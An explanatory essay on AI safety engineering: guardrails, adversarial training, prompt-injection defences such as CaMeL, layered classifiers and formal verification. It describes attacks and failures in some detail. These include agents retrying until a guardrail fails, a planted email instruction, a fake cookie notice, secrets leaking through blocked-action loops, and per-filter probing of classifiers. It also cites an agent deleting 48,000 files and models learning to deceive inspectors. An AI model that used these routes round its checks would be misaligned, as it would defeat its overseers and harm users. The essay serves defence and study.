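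Keeping several theories helps with the kind of error that the ambulance search exploited, but averaging their predictions isn't enough. Because dispatchers have always logged calls immediately, the dispatch records fit equally well with the theory that a patient's wait starts when the patient dials and the theory that it starts when a dispatcher logs the call. Suppose that the AI gives each theory a probability of 50% and considers a plan to log calls only when the ambulance arrives. The logging theory predicts a wait of zero, and the dialing theory predicts 11 minutes. The average is 5.5 minutes, compared with 7.0 for the best honest plan, so a search for the lowest average would choose the harmful plan. A more cautious rule, against any plan with a substantial chance of making patients wait longer, would reject it.

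Bengio and colleagues accept that some of the dangers of agents could return if people ask the AI for plans. Picking the plans most likely to succeed might amount to maximising a reward, and a goal that is hard to reach safely might lead the AI to loopholes in the safety rules. A search would do most harm where every theory the AI has considered is wrong in the same way. They compare looking for good theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, since there could always be another one somewhere nobody has visited. Giving the AI every theory scientists have proposed would help, but not with facts no scientist has discovered.

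Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. The guardrail would allow for uncertainty in its estimates. If it estimates the risk of an action at 0.5%, with an uncertainty range that reaches 3%, and the limit is 1%, it should refuse. This protects against errors that nobody is trying to exploit, but an agent that keeps proposing variations is harder to stop. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Cutting off the agent after a few refusals would help a great deal. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail could also detect suspicious requests and spend extra computing time on them, to close a loophole while somebody is trying to use it.

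They argue that more computing power would make the Scientist AI safer, because its training has a single correct solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. An agent that maximises a reward may instead use the extra computing to find ways to cheat. This is a real advantage, but the guarantee holds only as computing power grows without limit. If the agent's resources grow as fast as the guardrail's, the guardrail may never get far enough ahead.

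*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues separately for the predictor's accuracy and its safety, and derives a bound on the risk under stated assumptions. It requires, among other things, that the consequences of a prediction not influence training. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a system in which the predictor would assess an agent's proposed action, such as installing a software patch, before the agent carries it out. Other controls, partly independent of the predictor, would also check the action.

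### Might powerful opponents never appear?

In the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Shah listed several ways people might avoid ever facing a powerful search for weaknesses. They might agree not to build the most powerful systems if the problem proves too hard. Very capable AI might have no explicit goals, much as people often don't know what they are ultimately aiming for. AI might make people more capable, so that no search is ever much stronger than the people overseeing it. Or researchers might learn to make slightly more capable systems safe, and use each generation to design the next. Shah also considered whether developers could just patch each problem as they noticed it, but liked this argument least because it wasn't clear what counts as a patch.

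Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating a powerful opponent, and thinks that avoiding it is most of the difficulty. A system too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to matter, and the range of capability between useful and dangerous may be very narrow. Yudkowsky therefore wanted methods that would still work if an AI became much more capable than its developers intended.

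Shah agreed that such methods would be better, other things being equal, but expected them to take much more time and effort. He hoped that AI systems would first fail in non-catastrophic ways that would alert researchers to dangers they hadn't imagined. He assumed that progress would be gradual, and said he would be much less optimistic if he came to expect a sudden jump.

There have been many early failures, from the boat that circled a lagoon to the agent that deleted 48,000 files. They have been useful warnings, but developers can't always fix a failure they notice. KataGo's developer knew about the ring attack and trained against it, but new versions of the attack still worked.

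The plan to go one generation at a time also needs every step to succeed. If each generation has a 95% chance of producing a safe successor, the chance that 20 in a row will do so is about 36%. The odds are better if a generation can find and repair the mistakes it inherits, but then the systems must stay safe despite those mistakes until they are repaired.

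## Can a system be safe when some of its parts can be exploited?

Developers who expect mistakes in their system can try to harden each part until nobody can exploit it. They can also accept that some part will fail and arrange the others so that the failure does little damage. AI research began mostly with hardening, while ordinary computer security has long relied on both.

### Three ways to harden a model

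In 2018 Christiano described three techniques for making a model behave acceptably on every input, including ones nobody has tested. He wanted to rule out only malign failures, in which a model uses its abilities to do something actively harmful, and accepted that it would still make ordinary mistakes. He also assumed an overseer smarter than the model, who could recognise a malign failure on seeing one.

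The best known of the three is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on the failures that a red team finds. But a search that finds no failures doesn't show that the model has none. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. Testers who found the failures in order would have 15 after a day and 23 after a year. If ordinary use turned up failures at the same rate, a thousand copies of the finished system would run into ten more in their first year. Adversarial training can also hide a weakness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites image classifiers that became robust in a tiny region around each training image. This defeated the usual attacks, but the classifiers still failed on images that attackers had prepared against other networks.

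Verification means proving that no input makes the model behave badly. This requires an exact definition of "badly", which nobody can give for most tasks. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition, then proving that a fast model never does anything the slow one would rate as catastrophic. A commenter thought this was possible in theory but would take a great deal of computation, because a proof about all inputs would require running the slow model far more often than training does. Christiano replied that the computation needed might be modest for a property that nearly any similar model would have.

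Transparency means examining the model's internal workings. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to do mathematics. The humans solve every problem they are given, but only because they believe they will die otherwise. Reading their thoughts would reveal this motive, even though testing never would. He was hopeful about finding malign failures this way, because training only makes a part of a model capable if that part is used during training, when inspectors can watch it. But nobody can guarantee that an inspection tool shows every kind of failure. As with auditing tools, training away the failures that inspectors see may leave the ones they miss. Christiano therefore advised developers who doubted their tools to treat finding even one malign failure as a near miss and rework the project.

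### Twenty-six minutes

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training in 2022. A language model wrote continuations of stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which somebody was injured. Injuries stood in for catastrophes, so the aim was to let none through. Contractors wrote passages that fooled the classifier, sometimes with the help of a software tool, and the researchers trained the classifier on those passages.

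This training increased the time a contractor needed to find a new failure from about 20 minutes to 44 by hand, and from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text, and the researchers could make it very strict without much effect on the quality of the stories.

The training therefore doubled an attacker's work with almost no downside, but a contractor with the tool could still beat the classifier in 26 minutes. Raising that to a year of continuous searching would take more than 14 further doublings. KataGo's repeated losses to new ring attacks give little reason to expect those doublings to be easy.

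Some failures depend on inputs that no tester can produce, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048. Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe a kind of input without producing an example. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, proposed that the adversary look for a description $\alpha$ that makes

$$\Pr[x \text{ fits } \alpha] \times \Pr[\text{the model behaves unacceptably on } x \mid x \text{ fits } \alpha]$$

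as large as possible, where $x$ is an input the model will meet in use. Training then penalises the model by that amount. If the factors have a 1% chance of turning up and the model would certainly misbehave on seeing them, the penalty is 0.01, even though nobody has factored the number. A more capable version of the model estimates both probabilities by inspecting the original, so the method depends on transparency. A critic worried that a model trained this way might learn to look acceptable to the inspector. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but thought it manageable if the inspection began before the model had learned to deceive.

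### Designing for failure

FAR AI proposed a different approach called fault-tolerant alignment. Adversarial robustness is like fixing the flaws in a program, while fault tolerance is like limiting what the program is allowed to do so that a flaw does less damage. Some core part still has to be trustworthy, but developers only have to secure that small core instead of a large, complicated system.

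Developers can protect the helpers that train or check a main model by keeping the main model from accessing them wherever possible. For example, the model can't practise against an auditing tool it can't query. Developers can also use several helpers that work in different ways, such as one that attacks the model and one that inspects its internals, and investigate if any helper raises an alarm. Averaging the helpers' scores would be weaker, because the main model could combine tricks aimed at each helper into one answer.

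A helper that supplies the training signal can't be isolated like this, because the main model has to learn from its scores. FAR AI suggested periodically returning the main model to an earlier version and retraining it with the latest helper. The helper then only needs to avoid falling for the same attack repeatedly, rather than resist every attack the first time. Differences in behavior between the retrained model and the old one may also show where the old one had exploited a mistake. FAR AI offered these ideas as directions for research, not as tested methods.

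### Keeping a stranger's text out of the plan

The most developed fault-tolerant designs protect agents from prompt injection. As the programmer Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in its user's request while ignoring those in a stranger's text. In 2023 he proposed dividing the work between two models. The planner reads the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a reader that has no tools.

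Debenedetti and colleagues built on this in CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planner writes a short program that fetches the email, has the reader extract an address from it, and sends the reminder to that address. It finishes the program before anything fetches the email.
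2. An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out the program line by line, fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. The reader extracts the address. Since the address comes from the email, the interpreter labels it untrusted as well.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, such as "only send email to trusted addresses". If the address isn't on the list, the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

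The labels close a gap in Willison's original proposal. Without them, if an attacker could replace Bob's address in the email, the two models would follow the right plan but send the message to the attacker.

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. If $u$ is the request and $x$ is the untrusted text, an ordinary agent's plan is a function of both, $\pi(u, x)$, so an attacker can search for the $x$ that gives the worst plan. CaMeL's plan is $\pi(u)$, which stays the same however many versions of $x$ the attacker tries. The language model that reads $x$ may be as easy to fool as any other, but it can't add an action to the plan.

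An attacker can still influence which of the planned actions the system takes. If the plan is to accept a quote when the model reading it judges it reasonable and decline it otherwise, the attacker only has to fool that model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, adds that CaMeL assumes the request is trustworthy and the policies are correct, and that several steps could still combine to cause harm even if the policies allow each one.

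### What the separation costs

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace messages. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's published code on the full benchmark, none of the 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

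Most of the loss comes from the policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) each tested CaMeL with its policies on and off. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks it completed.

| Tasks | Model | Policies off | Policies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace messages | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71% | 24% |
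| Workplace messages | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 29% |
| Workplace messages | GPT-5.4 | 81% | 24% |
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 38% |

Many of the lost tasks require something the policies forbid. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill using the details in it, the account number has to come from an untrusted file. Even a better model can't complete such a task without breaking the policy. The other losses seem to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, with policies off, CaMeL lowered success on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

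Planning is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out what to do in every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. Its plans averaged 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. On tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected agent succeeded 28% of the time on its first attempt and 57% when given five attempts.

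Foerster and colleagues also showed how to exploit the branches in an agent's plan. They hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. The agent was still following its plan, which included closing cookie notices. Two extra checks, one comparing the screenshot with the page's code and the other using a second model, didn't reliably stop such attacks.

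### Two repairs from 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL, and asked the team to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent's planner never read the data, but its program pasted the summary into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned to email the data to the outsider.

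The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a sealed package of data. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. In tests of five models on 949 attack cases each, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with the sealed packages. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection. The argument that the plan can't depend on the attacker's text is therefore better evidence of security than the zero success rate. On the industrial maintenance tasks, the sealed packages lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

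Garby and colleagues describe two ways a secret can leak despite CaMeL's labelling. In the first, a program sets a note to "rich" and changes it only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the note doesn't change, so CaMeL never labels it as depending on the balance. The program can then email an outsider whenever the note still reads "rich". The second uses the loop that restarts the agent after the interpreter blocks an action. Whether a block occurred can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and the loop lets an attacker repeat the process to learn more. At one fact per run, a four-digit PIN would leak in about 14 runs.

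Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such holes. They proved that if two runs of any LLMbda program differ only in their secret data, the public results have the same probabilities, except that the secret may affect whether a run finishes. A similar result covers untrusted data. A computer checked the proof, which applies to the interpreter that runs the agents.

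The language also lets a plan mark specific untrusted data as trusted, which allows many of the tasks that CaMeL's policies forbid. On the banking tasks, the agent completed about twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file and the attacker had rewritten the file, which no labelling can prevent without also preventing the task.

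### Permissions, limits and approvals

Simpler safeguards also limit the damage when a model is fooled. Progent, one of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, restricts an agent's tools to those the user's request calls for. It cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini from 52.4% to 7.7%, and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points across the models. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a similar drop, 8.6 points, for a permission system that covers agents working on behalf of other agents. The main weakness is that an attacker can still misuse any permission the task requires, such as permission to make payments when an agent has to pay bills.

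A rate limit caps how often somebody can try. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker with $n$ attempts gets through at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.002$, as for hidden instructions against Opus 5, that probability is 2% for 10 attempts and 86% for 1,000. A limit per account does little against someone who can open a hundred accounts, or who plants instructions on a web page and waits for agents to read them. Limits on the agent's own actions are harder to bypass. If an agent can spend at most £200 a day and somebody checks its spending every evening, it can't lose more than £200 before the check, however the attacker got in.

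Human approval can stop a harmful action that every automatic check has missed, but people stop reading the requests if they come too often. Willison reports that CaMeL's designers listed this fatigue among its limitations. Asking only about irreversible actions would greatly reduce the number of requests. In the sample of agent actions that Anthropic studied, 0.8% looked irreversible, so at that rate a user would get about 8 requests per 1,000 actions instead of 1,000. Each request also has to show what the action will do. The developer who lost 48,000 files would probably have approved a request to delete some temporary copies, because the request wouldn't have shown that the folders pointed elsewhere.

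### Several filters in a row

Developers often put one classifier in front of a model and another behind it. If the two miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks and wrongly block shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, then together they miss

$$m_1 m_2 \quad \text{of attacks and block} \quad 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2) \quad \text{of harmless requests.}$$

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests will together miss 1% of attacks and wrongly block about 4% of legitimate requests. Each further filter like these divides the misses by ten and adds about two percentage points of false alarms.

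In early 2025, Anthropic tested a system with two classifiers, one reading users' requests and the other reading the model's answers. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by about 24%. The increase in refusals is small, but a service that handles ten million harmless requests a day would refuse 38,000 more of them. In a public contest that February, four people got past all eight levels of the protected system, one of them using the same method at every level.

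Multiplying the layers' failure rates also overstates safety if attackers can work on each layer separately. Suppose each of two filters lets through one in a thousand variations of an attack. An attacker who has to get past both at once needs about a million tries. If the system reveals which filter blocked a request, and the attacker can change the request to pass one filter without affecting the other's result, about 2,000 tries are enough. Returning the same refusal whichever filter blocked the request makes this harder.

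### Why an exact checker resists search

All these classifiers are learned, and a long enough search tends to find their mistakes. Some checkers don't have this problem. Suppose a program generates answers until a checker accepts one. Let $a$ be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and $b$ the chance that it is wrong and accepted anyway. The chance that the accepted answer is wrong is

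$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Suppose a learned checker accepts one in 10,000 wrong answers, so $b = 1/10{,}000$. If a tenth of the attempts are correct, about 0.1% of the accepted answers will be wrong. That share rises to about half if one attempt in 10,000 is correct, and to about 99% if one in a million is. The checker is equally accurate in all three cases, but fewer attempts are correct on harder problems, so wrong answers make up more of what it accepts. An attacker, or training that rewards acceptance, increases that share further by raising $b$.

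For an exact checker, $b$ is zero, so a longer search can only improve the chance of a correct answer. A program that checks formal proofs comes close to this because it verifies each step against fixed rules of logic, without judging whether the argument looks convincing. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs is therefore an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is also small enough for people to verify.

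Mathematicians now depend on a system being safe even though some of its parts can be exploited. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's core checker has had bugs, like any software, but that programmers have written versions of it in several languages. To be accepted by all of them, a false proof would have to exploit the same bug in each.

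The checker is exact only about the statement it receives. AlphaEvolve's false solution passed because the checking program allowed a tiny rounding error.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Exact checking is most useful for the ordinary software around a model, where engineers can state precisely what should never happen. Until recently, it took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

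The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can never try every input, because there are about $10^{241}$ possible inputs of just 100 bytes. Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical statements, then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions, whatever the input. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), the work also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and over 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the corrected versions.

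Each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into it. These proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, in a mathematical model of Linux. They cover crashes and similar faults, so a library could pass even if it decoded every photograph incorrectly. Metz writes more generally in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything its users will do.

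The software that runs may also differ from the software in the proof. Anthropic and collaborators at StarkWare and two universities built FlashProve, which produces evidence that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. They proved that its method is sound. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team won't promise that the published paper, the formal proof and the working code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

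Researchers still mostly can't prove that language models themselves are safe, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful request or a misleading answer. A proof can show that an agent will never leave its sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer, or use a tool without permission. But an agent allowed to write to customers could still send them all a false statement, and the proof would still hold.
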